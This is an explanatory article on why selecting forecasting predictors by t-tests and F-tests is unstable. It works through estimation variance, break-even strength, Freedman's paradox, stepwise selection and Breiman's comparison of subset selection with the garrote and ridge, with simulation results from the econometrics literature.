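# Pretesting predictors before forecasting: unstable t-test selection, forecast variance and the alternatives

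## The problem of many predictors and a short sample

Economic forecasters often have more candidate predictors than their data can support. A predictor is any series whose current value might help forecast a later value of another series, as unemployment might help forecast inflation. One common way to shorten the list is pretesting, in which the forecaster runs significance tests on the candidates, keeps the ones that pass, and forecasts from a regression on those. Pretesting is easy to carry out, but on a slightly different sample the same tests often select different predictors, which changes the forecast.

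Forecasters may want to drop predictors when they have many of them and a short sample. Suppose a forecaster needs next month's US inflation rate and has 30 indicators of economic activity, such as industrial production, housing starts and hours worked. Ten years of monthly figures give only 120 observations from which to estimate 30 coefficients. This situation is common. In *How Useful is Bagging in Forecasting Economic Time Series?*, Kilian and Inoue study whether activity indicators reduce the error of US inflation forecasts. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2004) consider a harder hypothetical case, with 100 predictors and 240 months of data, and say that ordinary regression "will work poorly".

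### The forecasting regression

The forecaster's model is a weighted sum of the predictors plus an error:

y(t+1) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + βₙxₙ(t) + ε(t+1)

Here y(t+1) is next month's inflation, x₁(t) to xₙ(t) are this month's values of the n candidate predictors, and ε(t+1), which has variance σ², is the part of inflation that can't be predicted from them. All the series are in deviations from their means, so the equation needs no constant. The forecaster estimates the unknown coefficients β from T past observations by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

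Another sample of the same length would give different estimates. The standard error of a coefficient measures how much its estimate would typically vary between such samples. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a t-statistic far from zero is evidence that the true coefficient is not zero.

In-sample fit is how closely the regression matches the observations used to estimate it. Out-of-sample fit is how closely it matches other observations, and this is the only fit a forecaster cares about. Adding a predictor can never raise the in-sample sum of squared errors, because least squares can always set the new coefficient to zero, but it can easily make the forecasts worse.

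The forecaster has three basic options. The full-model forecast keeps all 30 predictors. The no-predictor forecast drops them all and uses only a mean, or inflation's own past. The pretest forecast keeps whichever predictors pass their tests. The usual yardstick for comparing them is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For any fixed list of predictors it has three parts:

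MSFE = σ² + squared bias + estimation variance

The first part is noise that no forecast built on these predictors can avoid. Squared bias is the error from leaving out predictors that matter, and estimation variance is the error from using estimated coefficients in place of the true ones. The full model has no bias and the most estimation variance, while the no-predictor forecast is the other way round. (The pretest forecast is harder to place, since its list of predictors is itself a product of the sample.)

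### What each coefficient costs

The size of the estimation variance is easiest to work out when the predictors are uncorrelated with one another and the forecaster has standardised them to a variance of one. Each estimated coefficient then has a variance of about σ²/T around its true value. The error of the full-model forecast is

ε(T+1) + Σ (βᵢ − β̂ᵢ) xᵢ(T)

where β̂ᵢ is the estimate of βᵢ. Squaring this and averaging makes the cross terms vanish. What is left is σ² from the noise and, for each predictor, the variance of its coefficient times the variance of the predictor, which is σ²/T times one. So

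MSFE of the full model ≈ σ² + nσ²/T

Each coefficient adds about σ²/T to the MSFE, whether or not its predictor is useful. With 30 predictors and 120 observations, the total addition is 30σ²/120, or 0.25σ². The average squared residual in the sample falls by the same amount, to about 0.75σ², because least squares fits some of the noise. If all 30 indicators were worthless, the regression would still appear to explain about a quarter of the variance of past inflation, and its forecasts would have an MSFE a quarter higher than forecasts that ignored the indicators. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, make the general point that when the smaller model is true, the larger one should be expected to forecast worse, because estimating coefficients whose true values are zero adds noise.

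The figure of σ²/T is a first-order approximation, good when n is a small fraction of T. The true cost rises faster. If the predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the exact expected addition to MSFE is σ²n/(T − n − 1), which grows steeply as n comes near T:

| Predictors (n), with T = 120 | First-order cost, n/T | Exact cost, n/(T − n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08σ² | 0.09σ² |
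| 30 | 0.25σ² | 0.34σ² |
| 60 | 0.50σ² | 1.02σ² |
| 90 | 0.75σ² | 3.10σ² |
| 110 | 0.92σ² | 12.2σ² |

For Stock and Watson's 100 predictors and 240 months, the same two formulas give 0.42σ² and 0.72σ². Once n exceeds T, least squares has no unique solution. Correlation among the predictors is a further difficulty, which Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, list separately from the ratio n/T. When predictors nearly duplicate one another, least squares can hardly separate their coefficients, and the estimates can have a very large variance.

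### The break-even rule

Dropping a predictor saves σ²/T of estimation variance and adds βᵢ² of squared bias. It is convenient to measure both in units of σ²/T. Define the strength of a predictor, τ, as its true coefficient divided by the standard error of its estimate. With standardised, uncorrelated predictors this is

τ = √T β/σ

so that β² = τ²σ²/T. Dropping the predictor therefore costs τ² and keeping it costs 1. Keeping it lowers the MSFE only if τ is greater than 1 in absolute value.

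Strength is also the value around which the t-statistic varies from sample to sample, which is why econometricians call it the non-centrality of the test. With 120 observations, a strength of 1 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.09σ, or a predictor that accounts for a little under 1% of the variance of the target. That is a low bar for one indicator. For 30 at once it is considerable: the full model beats the no-predictor forecast only if the squared strengths add up to more than 30, which means that the indicators together must truly explain more than about 20% of the variance of inflation. (The exact cost in the table would put this at about 25%.)

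Selecting predictors is attractive when their strengths differ. Suppose that 5 of the 30 have a strength of 3 and the other 25 a strength of 0.5. Dropping all of them adds 0.43σ² to the unavoidable noise, keeping all of them adds 0.25σ², and keeping only the strong five adds 0.09σ². But forecasters don't know the strengths. They have to judge each τ from its t-statistic, which varies around τ with a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the threshold itself.

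The rule is old and also holds under more general conditions. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, credit Trenkler and Toutenburg (1992) with a version for normally distributed errors and cite a related result by Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace (1968). Their own version allows for non-normal errors and for predictors that depend on the target's past. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, analyse a regression with a constant and two correlated predictors. With both predictors, the MSFE is σ²(1 + 3/T), which includes σ²/T for each estimated coefficient. Without the second, it is (σ² + τ²σ²/T)(1 + 2/T), because the omitted predictor's contribution becomes part of the noise. The two are equal when τ² = T/(T + 2), whatever the correlation between the predictors. With 50 observations, the break-even strength τ is 0.98.

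Very short samples can instead raise the threshold. Lukas and Hillebrand (2014), in *Bagging Weak Predictors*, simulated forecasts from a single, moderately persistent predictor with a strength of exactly 1, at which forecasts with and without the predictor should be equally accurate. With 25 observations, the error beyond unavoidable noise was about a third higher with the predictor than without it. With 200 observations, it was about a tenth higher. So 1 is a good working threshold for a sample of 120, but probably somewhat too low for a sample of 25.

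Clark and McCracken also checked the rule by simulation, using a process modelled on monthly US stock returns with net share issuance as the predictor. The noise variance was 18.0 and the sample had 240 months, so estimating an unnecessary coefficient should raise the average squared error by about 18/240, or 0.075. When the true coefficient was zero, including the predictor raised the error by 0.094, which agrees with the formula to within simulation error. At a coefficient of 0.229, the break-even value here, the forecasts with and without the predictor were statistically indistinguishable, and at 0.3 the predictor helped. Clark and McCracken estimated a coefficient of 0.23 from actual data for 1956 to 2002. If that estimate is right, a forecaster with twenty years of data would have had almost nothing to gain or lose by using the predictor.

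### Why a significance test answers a different question

The usual t-test tests whether β is zero, but the forecaster needs to know whether β is more than one standard error from zero. A predictor with a strength of 0.5 has a nonzero coefficient, so a test that rejects zero is correct, yet the forecast would be better without that predictor. Clark and McCracken, and Lukas and Hillebrand, start from this mismatch. They offer it as one reason, along with changes in the relation over time, why predictors that are significant in-sample so often fail to improve forecasts out of sample.

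Clark and McCracken's remedy is to change the hypothesis under test from "the coefficient is zero" to "the two forecasts are equally accurate", which means a strength of 1. The t-statistic stays the same, but the critical value rises. For one predictor at the 10% level, the t-statistic must exceed about 2.28 in absolute value instead of 1.64 (5.217 instead of 2.706 when squared). This hypothesis suits forecasting better, but 2.28 is not necessarily the best cut-off. A test at the 10% level keeps the smaller model unless the evidence against it is strong, while a forecaster loses accuracy both by including a predictor that should be left out and by leaving out one that should be included.

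### Why economic predictors are often weak

A weak predictor has a true coefficient that is not zero but is about the same size as its standard error. The formula for τ shows several reasons an economic series might be a weak predictor. The noise σ may be large, as with stock returns, whose monthly movements are mostly unpredictable. Or β may be small because the target's own past already contains much of the same information.

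Correlation among the indicators also reduces their strength. Industrial production, hours worked and new orders, for example, all follow the business cycle. When two predictors have a correlation of ρ, the strength of each is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.9 leaves each with 44% of the strength it would have if the two were uncorrelated.

A forecaster who doubts that relations from thirty years ago still hold will estimate on recent data only, which reduces the sample length, T, and makes the estimates less precise. Lukas and Hillebrand did this for US inflation from the 1950s to 2013, with the change in unemployment or the growth of industrial production as a single predictor. With a 24-month estimation window, the regression with the predictor did not beat the forecast without it at any horizon. With a 60-month window, it did so only for forecasts a year ahead. The coefficients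 estimated from the shorter window also changed sign frequently, although economic theory is fairly clear about what the signs should be.

Weak predictors are hard to represent in most statistical theory, which describes what happens as T grows without limit. If β is a fixed number other than zero, τ = √T β/σ grows with the sample and passes any threshold. A coefficient of 0.05σ has a strength of 0.55 with 120 observations, 1 with 400 and 2 with 1,600. In the limit every predictor with a non-zero coefficient is worth keeping, so the theory omits the trade-off that a forecaster faces with 120 observations. Econometricians avoid this by supposing that the coefficient is b/√T for some constant b, so that it shrinks as the sample grows and τ stays at b/σ. They call such a coefficient local to zero. The assumption is a device for making large-sample formulas resemble the short sample in hand,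 not a claim that real effects shrink as data accumulate. Clark and McCracken, Lukas and Hillebrand, and Kilian and Inoue (2004), in *Bagging Time Series Models*, all rely on it.

Predictors that are weak individually may still be valuable together. Suppose all 30 indicators had a strength of 0.9. A forecaster following the break-even rule would drop each of them. Dropping them all adds 0.20σ² to the mean squared forecast error, which is better than the 0.25σ² added by keeping them all. But that 0.20σ² is real predictive content, about a sixth of the variance of inflation, and neither forecast benefits from it, because dropping the indicators omits it and keeping them adds even more estimation error. There is some evidence that such content exists. The Central Bank of Chile working paper *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* reports that machine-learning methods with many predictors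 forecast US inflation more accurately than the standard benchmarks.

A forecaster can also shrink a least-squares coefficient toward zero instead of keeping it whole or setting it to zero. In *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors*, Knox, Stock and Watson consider the case in which every predictor makes a small but non-zero contribution. They recall the classical result that least squares is inadmissible with three or more predictors, which means that some other estimator has an expected error that is never higher, whatever the true coefficients, and is lower for at least some values of the coefficients.

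## How F-tests and t-tests choose the predictors

For the forecaster with 30 indicators and 120 months of inflation data, the steps of a pretest are:

1. Estimate the full regression on all 30 indicators by least squares.
2. Run a joint F-test of the hypothesis that all 30 coefficients are zero. If it does not reject, drop every indicator and use the no-predictor forecast.
3. If it rejects, compare each indicator's t-statistic, in absolute value, with a critical value c.
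4. Drop the indicators that fall short of c and re-estimate the regression on the rest.
5. Put this month's values of the remaining indicators into the new regression. The result is the pretest forecast.

The F-statistic compares the sum of squared residuals without any indicators, RSS₀, with the sum from the full regression, RSS₁:

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/n] / [RSS₁/(T − n)]

If no indicator has predictive content, F averages close to 1. With 30 predictors and 120 observations, a 5% test rejects when F exceeds about 1.59.

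Many forecasters skip the joint test. *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2012) defines the pretest by its t-tests alone. The pretest is written as a weight function ψ(t), the share of the least-squares coefficient that the forecaster keeps, which is 1 if |t| > c and 0 otherwise. The paper's predictors are uncorrelated by construction, so dropping one leaves the other coefficients unchanged and step 4 has no effect. When predictors are correlated, the remaining coefficients change to include part of what the dropped predictors contributed.

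### One cut, stepwise selection and single tests

*Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (Raftery, 1995) calls the single cut in steps 3 and 4 the "screening" method. It can drop useful predictors when they are correlated. Suppose industrial production and hours worked have a correlation of 0.9, and each would have a strength of 2 if they were uncorrelated. The correlation reduces each strength to 0.87, so each t-test at the 5% level rejects only about 14% of the time. A joint test of the pair would reject more than 90% of the time. A forecaster who drops every predictor that fails its t-test at once will usually lose both indicators, though the forecast needs at least one of them.

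Backward elimination avoids this by dropping only the predictor with the smallest t-statistic, re-estimating, and repeating until every remaining predictor passes. Once hours worked is dropped, industrial production stands in for both and its strength rises to about 3.8. Forward selection starts with no predictors and adds whichever one improves the fit most, as long as its t-statistic passes. Some stepwise programs combine the two by checking after each addition whether an earlier predictor can now be dropped.

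A forecaster can also test each predictor alone, in a regression that contains no other candidate. This is quick, but it tests a different coefficient from the one in the full regression. An indicator whose true coefficient in the full regression is zero will usually pass alone if it has a correlation of 0.9 with a strong indicator. Two positively correlated indicators whose coefficients have opposite signs may each fail alone, even though they are useful together.

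### Standard errors when forecasts overlap

All of these variants need correct standard errors, and the usual ones are wrong for forecasts more than one month ahead. Suppose the target is inflation over the next 12 months. The errors of the forecasts made in January and February then share 11 months of shocks, so they are strongly correlated. For a single standardised predictor, the variance of the estimated coefficient is about

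(1/T) [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₁₁)]

where γⱼ is the covariance between the product of predictor and error in one month and the same product j months later. The usual formula includes only γ₀. Standard errors that estimate the other terms as well are called HAC, for heteroscedasticity and autocorrelation consistent, and Stock and Watson put HAC t-statistics into the pretest when they forecast several periods ahead. Kilian and Inoue also allow for serially correlated errors.

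If the monthly shocks are independent and the predictor has a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.9, the true standard error is about 2.9 times the usual one, and an irrelevant predictor would pass a nominal 5% test about half the time. HAC standard errors correct this in large samples, but 120 months contain only ten non-overlapping years, so the estimates of the γⱼ are rough. The joint test needs the same correction for 30 coefficients at once.

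### The critical values behind common rules

Forecasters often select predictors with an information criterion instead of a significance level. Each model's score combines its fit with a penalty for its k coefficients, and the forecaster chooses the model with the lowest score. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is T ln(RSS/T) + 2k. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2k with k ln T.

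With uncorrelated predictors, these rules are pretests under another name. Removing one predictor from a regression with k coefficients multiplies the sum of squared residuals by 1 + t²/(T − k). AIC therefore favours keeping the predictor if

T ln(1 + t²/(T − k)) > 2

When k is small relative to T, the left side is close to t², so the condition becomes |t| > √2. The same argument for BIC gives |t| > √(ln T).

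| Rule | Critical value (c) | Equivalent test level | Irrelevant predictors kept, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% test | 1.15 | 25% | 7.5 |
| AIC | 1.41 | 16% | 4.7 |
| 10% test | 1.64 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 5% test | 1.96 | 5% | 1.5 |
| BIC, T = 120 | 2.19 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| 1% test | 2.58 | 1% | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages for 30 predictors whose true coefficients are all zero. BIC becomes stricter as the sample grows, with a critical value of 2.34 at 240 observations. (Which of these values gives the best forecasts is a separate question, and depends on the strengths of the predictors.)

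The AIC cut-off of √2 holds only under conditions that Stock and Watson state: the predictors are uncorrelated, their number stays fixed as T grows, and the forecaster applies AIC to a sequence of models that adds predictors in order of their t-statistics, largest first. Treating the number of predictors as fixed is a poor approximation with 30 predictors and 120 observations. With k = 30, the exact AIC formula keeps the thirtieth predictor if its t-statistic exceeds 1.23, which is roughly a 22% test. For BIC the cut-off is 1.91. AICc, a small-sample version of AIC with a heavier penalty, raises the AIC cut-off to about 1.7. With correlated predictors no single critical value exists, because each t-statistic depends on which other predictors are in the regression.

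### When the F-test and the t-tests disagree

If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, the F-statistic is simply the average of the squared t-statistics:

F = (t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)/n

A squared t-statistic averages about 1 + τ², where τ is the predictor's strength, so F averages about 1 plus the mean squared strength. The joint F-test therefore responds to the total predictive content of the candidates, while a t-test responds to the content of one. The F-test's rejection rate depends on the sum of the squared strengths, which is the non-centrality of the F distribution. Two cases with 30 predictors and 120 observations, tested at the 5% level, show how much the results of the two tests can differ.

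| | All 30 strengths equal 1 | One strength of 3, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared strengths | 30 | 9 |
| Average F-statistic, approximately | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Joint F-test rejects | 79% | 23% |
| t-test rejects | 17% for each predictor | 85% for the strong predictor, 5% for each other one |
| Predictors kept if there is no joint test | 5.1 | 2.3 |

When every strength is 1, the F-test usually detects predictive content in the indicators, and the t-tests then discard about 25 of the 30. The five that remain are no better than the rest. Their estimates happened to be large in this sample, and another sample would probably produce a different five. An article in the market research magazine Quirk's notes that a significant F-test with insignificant t-tests is not always a sign of collinearity, and in this example the predictors are completely uncorrelated.

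When only one of 30 candidate predictors is strong and the other 29 are irrelevant, the joint F-test usually misses it. The test averages the squared t-statistics, so the one predictor's strength of 3 is spread over all 30 candidates, and the average falls below the critical value of 1.59 in 77% of samples. A forecaster who then drops all the predictors loses the strong one, which adds 9σ²/120, or 0.075σ², to the MSFE. Using t-tests alone would keep the strong predictor in 85% of samples but would also let in an average of 1.45 irrelevant ones.

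So the joint test helps when all the candidates on a long list are worthless and hurts when a few of them are good, but a forecaster seldom knows which is the case.

### Irrelevant predictors that pass

About αn of n irrelevant candidates pass a test at level α. For 30 candidates at the 5% level, that is 1.5, and the chance that at least one passes is 79%. Cutting this chance to 5% would require raising the critical value to about 3.14, and a predictor with a strength of 3 would then fail more than half the time.

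When all the coefficients are zero, the joint F-test rejects only 5% of the time, so running it first keeps irrelevant predictors out of the model in most samples. But in the samples where it rejects, the t-tests that follow no longer have a 5% error rate. With a single predictor, the F-test and the t-test are the same test, so a t-test run only after a significant F-test always rejects, even when the coefficient is zero. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) gives the error rate among reported results in this case as 100%.

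The effect is milder with 30 irrelevant predictors. After a significant F-test, each predictor passes its t-test about 13% of the time, so about four enter the forecast on average.

Irrelevant predictors also get in when other candidates are useful. With 5 predictors of strength 3 and 25 whose true coefficient is zero, a 5% test keeps on average 4.3 of the useful ones and 1.3 of the others. A 25% test keeps 4.8 and 6.3, so more than half of the selected predictors are noise. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, also found in simulations that a large percentage of the selected variables was noise in most samples, especially with many candidates relative to the number of observations.

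### Freedman's paradox

David Freedman showed in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983) how convincing a regression can look when its predictors are selected from random noise. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, using the last column as the target and the other 50 as predictors. He first ran a regression on all 50 predictors, then ran another on only those that were significant at the 25% level in the first.

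Others have since repeated the exercise with new random numbers. Raftery reports one sample. OSE Data Science's lecture notes, *Regression estimators of causal effects*, give one sample in full and plot the results of 100 more. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran the exercise 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| | Raftery, one sample | OSE Data Science, one sample | Alexej, average of 1,000 |
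|---|---|---|---|
| R², first pass | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| R², second pass | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| F-test p-value, first pass | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| F-test p-value, second pass | 0.00001 | 0.0006 | 0.011 |
| Predictors kept for the second pass | 21 | 19 | – |
| Significant at 5%, first pass | 7 | 3 | – |
| Significant at 5%, second pass | 14 | 6 | – |

Only 12.5 predictors should pass on average, so Raftery's sample was unusually striking and Alexej's averages are the better guide. The first-pass F-test has an average p-value of one half, as it should. The first-pass R² of 0.50 is also expected, because R² on pure noise is close to the ratio of predictors to observations, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. In the second pass the fit falls, yet the average F-statistic rises from 1.05 to 3.28, and the regression appears highly significant.

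The second pass tests the predictors on the same data that selected them, which raises its error rate. An irrelevant predictor's t-statistic lies outside ±1.15 in 25% of samples and outside ±1.96 in 5%. So among irrelevant predictors that pass a cut at 1.15, a fifth also lie outside ±1.96. A nominal 5% test therefore has a 20% error rate on these predictors, even before the forecaster re-estimates the model.

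Re-estimation makes it worse because the dropped predictors are the ones that fitted least. Removing them adds little to the sum of squared residuals but returns about 37 degrees of freedom. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the estimated noise variance falls by about 27%, which raises every t-statistic by about 17%, and about 38% of the surviving noise predictors pass the 5% test. The same calculation gives a second-pass F-statistic of about 4.0, compared with the value of about 1 expected under the null hypothesis. Alexej's average is lower because randomly generated predictors are slightly correlated in any one sample.

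Stepwise selection has the same problem. Raftery applied it to the same noise and got four predictors, all significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of one in a million for the regression as a whole. *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression* (L. S. Freedman, not David, with Pee and Midthune, 1992) traces part of the distortion to underestimating the noise variance, and says that this becomes a practical concern once the ratio of variables to observations exceeds 0.25. The inflation forecaster's 30 indicators and 120 months give a ratio of exactly 0.25.

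Selection distorts the coefficients used in the forecast as well as the p-values. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, simulated samples of 40 observations with seven irrelevant predictors and one weak one, whose true coefficient was 0.05 (a strength of about 0.3). When stepwise selection at the 15% level kept the weak predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. A predictor this weak passes only in samples where its estimated coefficient is exaggerated, and the pretest forecast then uses that coefficient at full weight.

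In a separate simulation with 20 irrelevant predictors, Lukacs and colleagues found that only 42% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value of zero. With a 5% selection level, none would contain it, because a predictor would be selected only if its interval excluded zero.

One remedy is to run the whole selection procedure on many artificial datasets with no predictive content and compare the final F-statistic from the real data with those from the artificial datasets. Lanzante (1984), in *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models*, reviews this approach for screened regressions in meteorology, but the paper's ready-made results apply only to predictors that are independent of one another and serially uncorrelated. The method corrects the error rate of the final test but doesn't improve the selection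 or the coefficients.

### When the candidates outnumber the observations

The full regression becomes useless for testing well before there are too many predictors to estimate it. With 110 independent, normally distributed predictors and 120 observations, the variance of each coefficient is about σ²/9 instead of σ²/120, so a predictor with a nominal strength of 3 has an actual strength of about 0.8. The noise variance also has to be estimated with only 10 degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% critical value to 2.23. As a result, even good predictors will mostly fail the t-test.

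When n equals T, least squares fits the sample perfectly and leaves no residuals from which to estimate the noise. When n exceeds T, the coefficients have no unique solution. In both cases the forecaster has no standard errors and can't run the joint F-test or the t-tests on the full regression, so they have to start with a smaller regression.

Testing each predictor alone is still possible, but 200 irrelevant candidates will yield about 10 false inclusions at the 5% level. Forward selection also works, since it starts from an empty regression, but the useful predictors it has not yet added act as extra noise. *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?* (2017) proves that when many predictors have real effects, forward selection picks its first irrelevant one after adding only a negligible fraction of the useful ones, even if the target contains no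 noise.

Another approach is to run many small regressions. Battey and Cox (2018), in *Large numbers of explanatory variables*, study a procedure for samples with few observations and a great many candidate predictors, of which relatively few matter. *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models* (2023) describes the first stage as a series of regressions on overlapping blocks of variables, which reduces the list to a manageable size. The second stage reports a set of models that fit about equally well instead of selecting one. That suits a scientist who wants to understand the data, but a forecaster still has to produce a single forecast from the set.

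Wasserman and Roeder (2009), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, keep the significance tests but move them to the end. They first fit a set of candidate models, for instance with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then choose one of these models by cross-validation, which compares forecasts for observations left out of the estimation, and use hypothesis tests to remove some of the remaining variables. The final tests avoid Freedman's problem if they use observations that were not used in the earlier stages. With 120 months of data, though, setting aside a third for testing would leave 80 months for fitting and choosing the models.

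## Why the include-or-drop decisions change from sample to sample

A pretest keeps a predictor when its t-statistic is above c or below −c. Since the t-statistic varies around the predictor's strength τ with a standard deviation of about 1, this happens with probability

p = [1 − Φ(c − τ)] + Φ(−c − τ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The term in brackets is the chance of a t-statistic above c. The last term is the chance of one below −c, which is negligible when the strength is well above zero.

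Suppose two forecasters run the same pretest, each on an independent sample from the same economy, in which no relation has changed. They disagree about a predictor if it passes in one sample and fails in the other, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The table applies this formula to 30 uncorrelated predictors of equal strength.

| Strength (τ) | Passes a 5% test (c = 1.96) | Decisions that differ, out of 30 | Passes AIC (c = 1.41) | Decisions that differ, out of 30 |
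|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.9 | 16% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 17% | 8.5 | 35% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 52% | 15.0 | 72% | 12.1 |
| 3 | 85% | 7.6 | 94% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.2 | 99.5% | 0.3 |

Castle and colleagues tabulate almost identical pass rates for tests at the 5% and 16% levels.

When every predictor has strength 1, the two forecasters each select about five of the 30 predictors, and their lists share fewer than one on average (30 × 0.17², or 0.87). In the more favourable case from earlier, with five predictors of strength 3 and 25 of strength 0.5, a 5% pretest selects exactly the five strong predictors in about 6% of samples. The selections from two samples differ on approximately five of the 30 predictors on average.

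Disagreement is greatest when p is one half. This happens when a predictor's strength is close to the critical value c, because its t-statistic is then as likely to fall on one side of c as on the other. Changing the critical value only changes which predictors are borderline. For example, moving from the 5% test to AIC makes the decisions more stable for strengths of 2 and above but less stable for strengths of 0 and 1, and the forecaster doesn't know the candidates' strengths.

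A joint F-test can make the decisions even less stable, because it decides about all 30 predictors at once. When every strength is 1, the test rejects in 79% of samples. If two forecasters have different samples, then in about a third of cases one goes on to select predictors while the other drops them all.

### More data and weak predictors

A longer sample can make the decisions about a weak predictor less stable. Take the predictor from earlier with a coefficient of 0.05σ, whose strength rises from 0.55 with 120 months of data to 2 with 1,600. Two samples disagree about it 16% of the time with 120 months, 28% with 400 and half the time with 1,600. Only after that does more data help, and the disagreement rate doesn't fall below 10% until the sample has about 5,200 months, or 433 years. A predictor whose true coefficient is zero passes a 5% test 5% of the time however long the sample is.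 (BIC avoids this, since its critical value rises with T.)

More data do help with strong predictors. In *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020) simulated a target that depended on five of 2,000 uncorrelated candidates. Those five explained 80% of its variance. Forward selection found 22% of them on average with 50 observations, and all of them in almost every sample with 100.

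### When correlated predictors replace one another

Forward selection did much worse when Wang and colleagues put the 2,000 candidates into groups with correlations of 0.1 to 0.9 and made the target depend on eight candidates. It found 29% of the eight with 100 observations and 72% with 200. Another of their simulations isolates the effect of correlation better, because it has predictors with equal coefficients in groups with different correlations. It used 900 candidates, 200 observations and twelve useful predictors that explained half the variance of the target. Forward selection found the predictor with the largest coefficient in 81% of samples when its correlation with the rest of its group was 0.1, in 72% when it was 0.4, and in 15% when it was 0.8.

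Include-or-drop decisions change from sample to sample partly because correlation between predictors inflates standard errors, which reduces strength, and partly because correlated predictors can take each other's place. For example, industrial production and hours worked, the pair from the previous section, have a correlation of 0.9. In the full regression, each has a strength of only 0.87, and their t-statistics have a correlation of −0.9 across samples. The sum of their coefficients is easy to estimate but the split between them is not, so when one estimate is too high, the other is usually too low. Both predictors pass a 5% test together in fewer than 1% of samples.

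In about 97% of samples, backward elimination keeps exactly one of the two indicators, which then has a strength of about 3.8. The two are equally good, so each is kept about half the time. Two independent samples will therefore select different indicators nearly half the time, even though both give clear evidence that the pair is useful.

Pretesting can also keep the wrong predictor. Suppose production has a strength of 4 when it is the only predictor, and the true coefficient on hours is zero. Hours will still fit better than production in nearly a fifth of samples, because its correlation of 0.9 with production gives it a strength of about 3.6 when used alone.

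### Breiman's account of instability

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls this behaviour instability and measures the harm it does. He considers methods that produce a sequence of regressions from simple to complex. Subset selection, for example, produces a regression with one predictor, then one with two, and so on. A method is unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in this sequence. Subset selection is unstable because changing a single observation can change which predictors are in the best regression of a given size. Ridge regression, which keeps every predictor and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, is stable.

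The forecaster must choose one regression from the sequence, usually by estimating the forecast error of each. Breiman defines the predictive loss as the true error of the chosen regression minus the true error of the best one in the sequence, which the forecaster cannot know for certain. When the sequence is unstable, the error varies erratically from one regression to the next, and the best one is hard to find.

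With uncorrelated predictors, the best subset of any size consists of the predictors with the largest t-statistics, so subset selection is a pretest whose critical value depends partly on the data. The weight on each least-squares coefficient jumps from 0 to 1 at that value. Breiman compared this with two versions of the garrote, a method that keeps a larger share of a coefficient the larger its t-statistic. In one version the share is t²/(t² + λ²), where the forecaster chooses λ. If λ is 2, the share rises from 0.47 to 0.52 as t goes from 1.9 to 2.1, while under a pretest with a critical value of 2 it jumps from 0 to 1. Breiman showed that this jump matters more as candidates are added. When the forecaster chooses with a test set as large as the original sample, the expected predictive loss of subset selection grows with the cube root of the number of candidates, while for ridge and both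 garrotes it stays bounded.

Breiman also simulated samples of 60 observations with 30 correlated predictors and chose among the regressions by cross-validation. The average predictive loss was 10.5 for subset selection, 4.3 and 3.1 for the two garrotes, and 3.6 for ridge. These are totals over 60 cases with a noise variance of 1, so the loss per forecast was about 0.18σ² for subset selection and between 0.05σ² and 0.07σ² for the others.

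A small predictive loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because even the best regression in the sequence may be poor. Breiman found this with ridge when the true coefficients were a mixture of large and small. In simulations with between 3 and 27 non-zero coefficients, the best subset regression was about as accurate as the best garrote, but subset selection lost this advantage when it had to choose a regression from the sequence. Ridge chose well, but its regressions were mostly worse. The garrotes produced accurate regressions and chose well among them, as did subset selection averaged over many perturbed copies of the data, an approach closely related to bagging.

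Instability also makes the chosen regression look more accurate than it is. With cross-validation that left out ten observations at a time, the estimated error of the chosen subset regression was on average 6.5 too low, or 0.11σ² per forecast. With one observation left out at a time, as is common, the estimate was on average 19.2 too low, or 0.32σ² per forecast.

### Inclusion frequencies

A forecaster with only one sample can still gauge how stable a selection is by resampling. In the bootstrap, the forecaster draws T observations from the sample at random with replacement, repeats the whole selection on the new sample, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. A predictor's inclusion frequency is the share of these resamples in which the procedure selects it. With monthly data, the forecaster should draw blocks of consecutive months, because drawing single months would destroy the serial correlation.

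Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018), in *Variable selection*, give a medical example that predicts body fat in 251 men from 13 body measurements. They always kept height and abdomen circumference and let backward elimination with AIC choose among the other eleven. It selected wrist, age, neck, forearm and chest. When they repeated the selection on bootstrap samples, wrist was included in 98% of them and age in 85%, but the next six measurements were each included in only 41% to 63%. Chest and thigh both had t-statistics of about 1.2 in absolute value in the full regression, and they were included in 51% and 48% of the bootstrap samples. The final regression includes chest and leaves out thigh, and a reader who saw only that regression could not tell how close the decision was.

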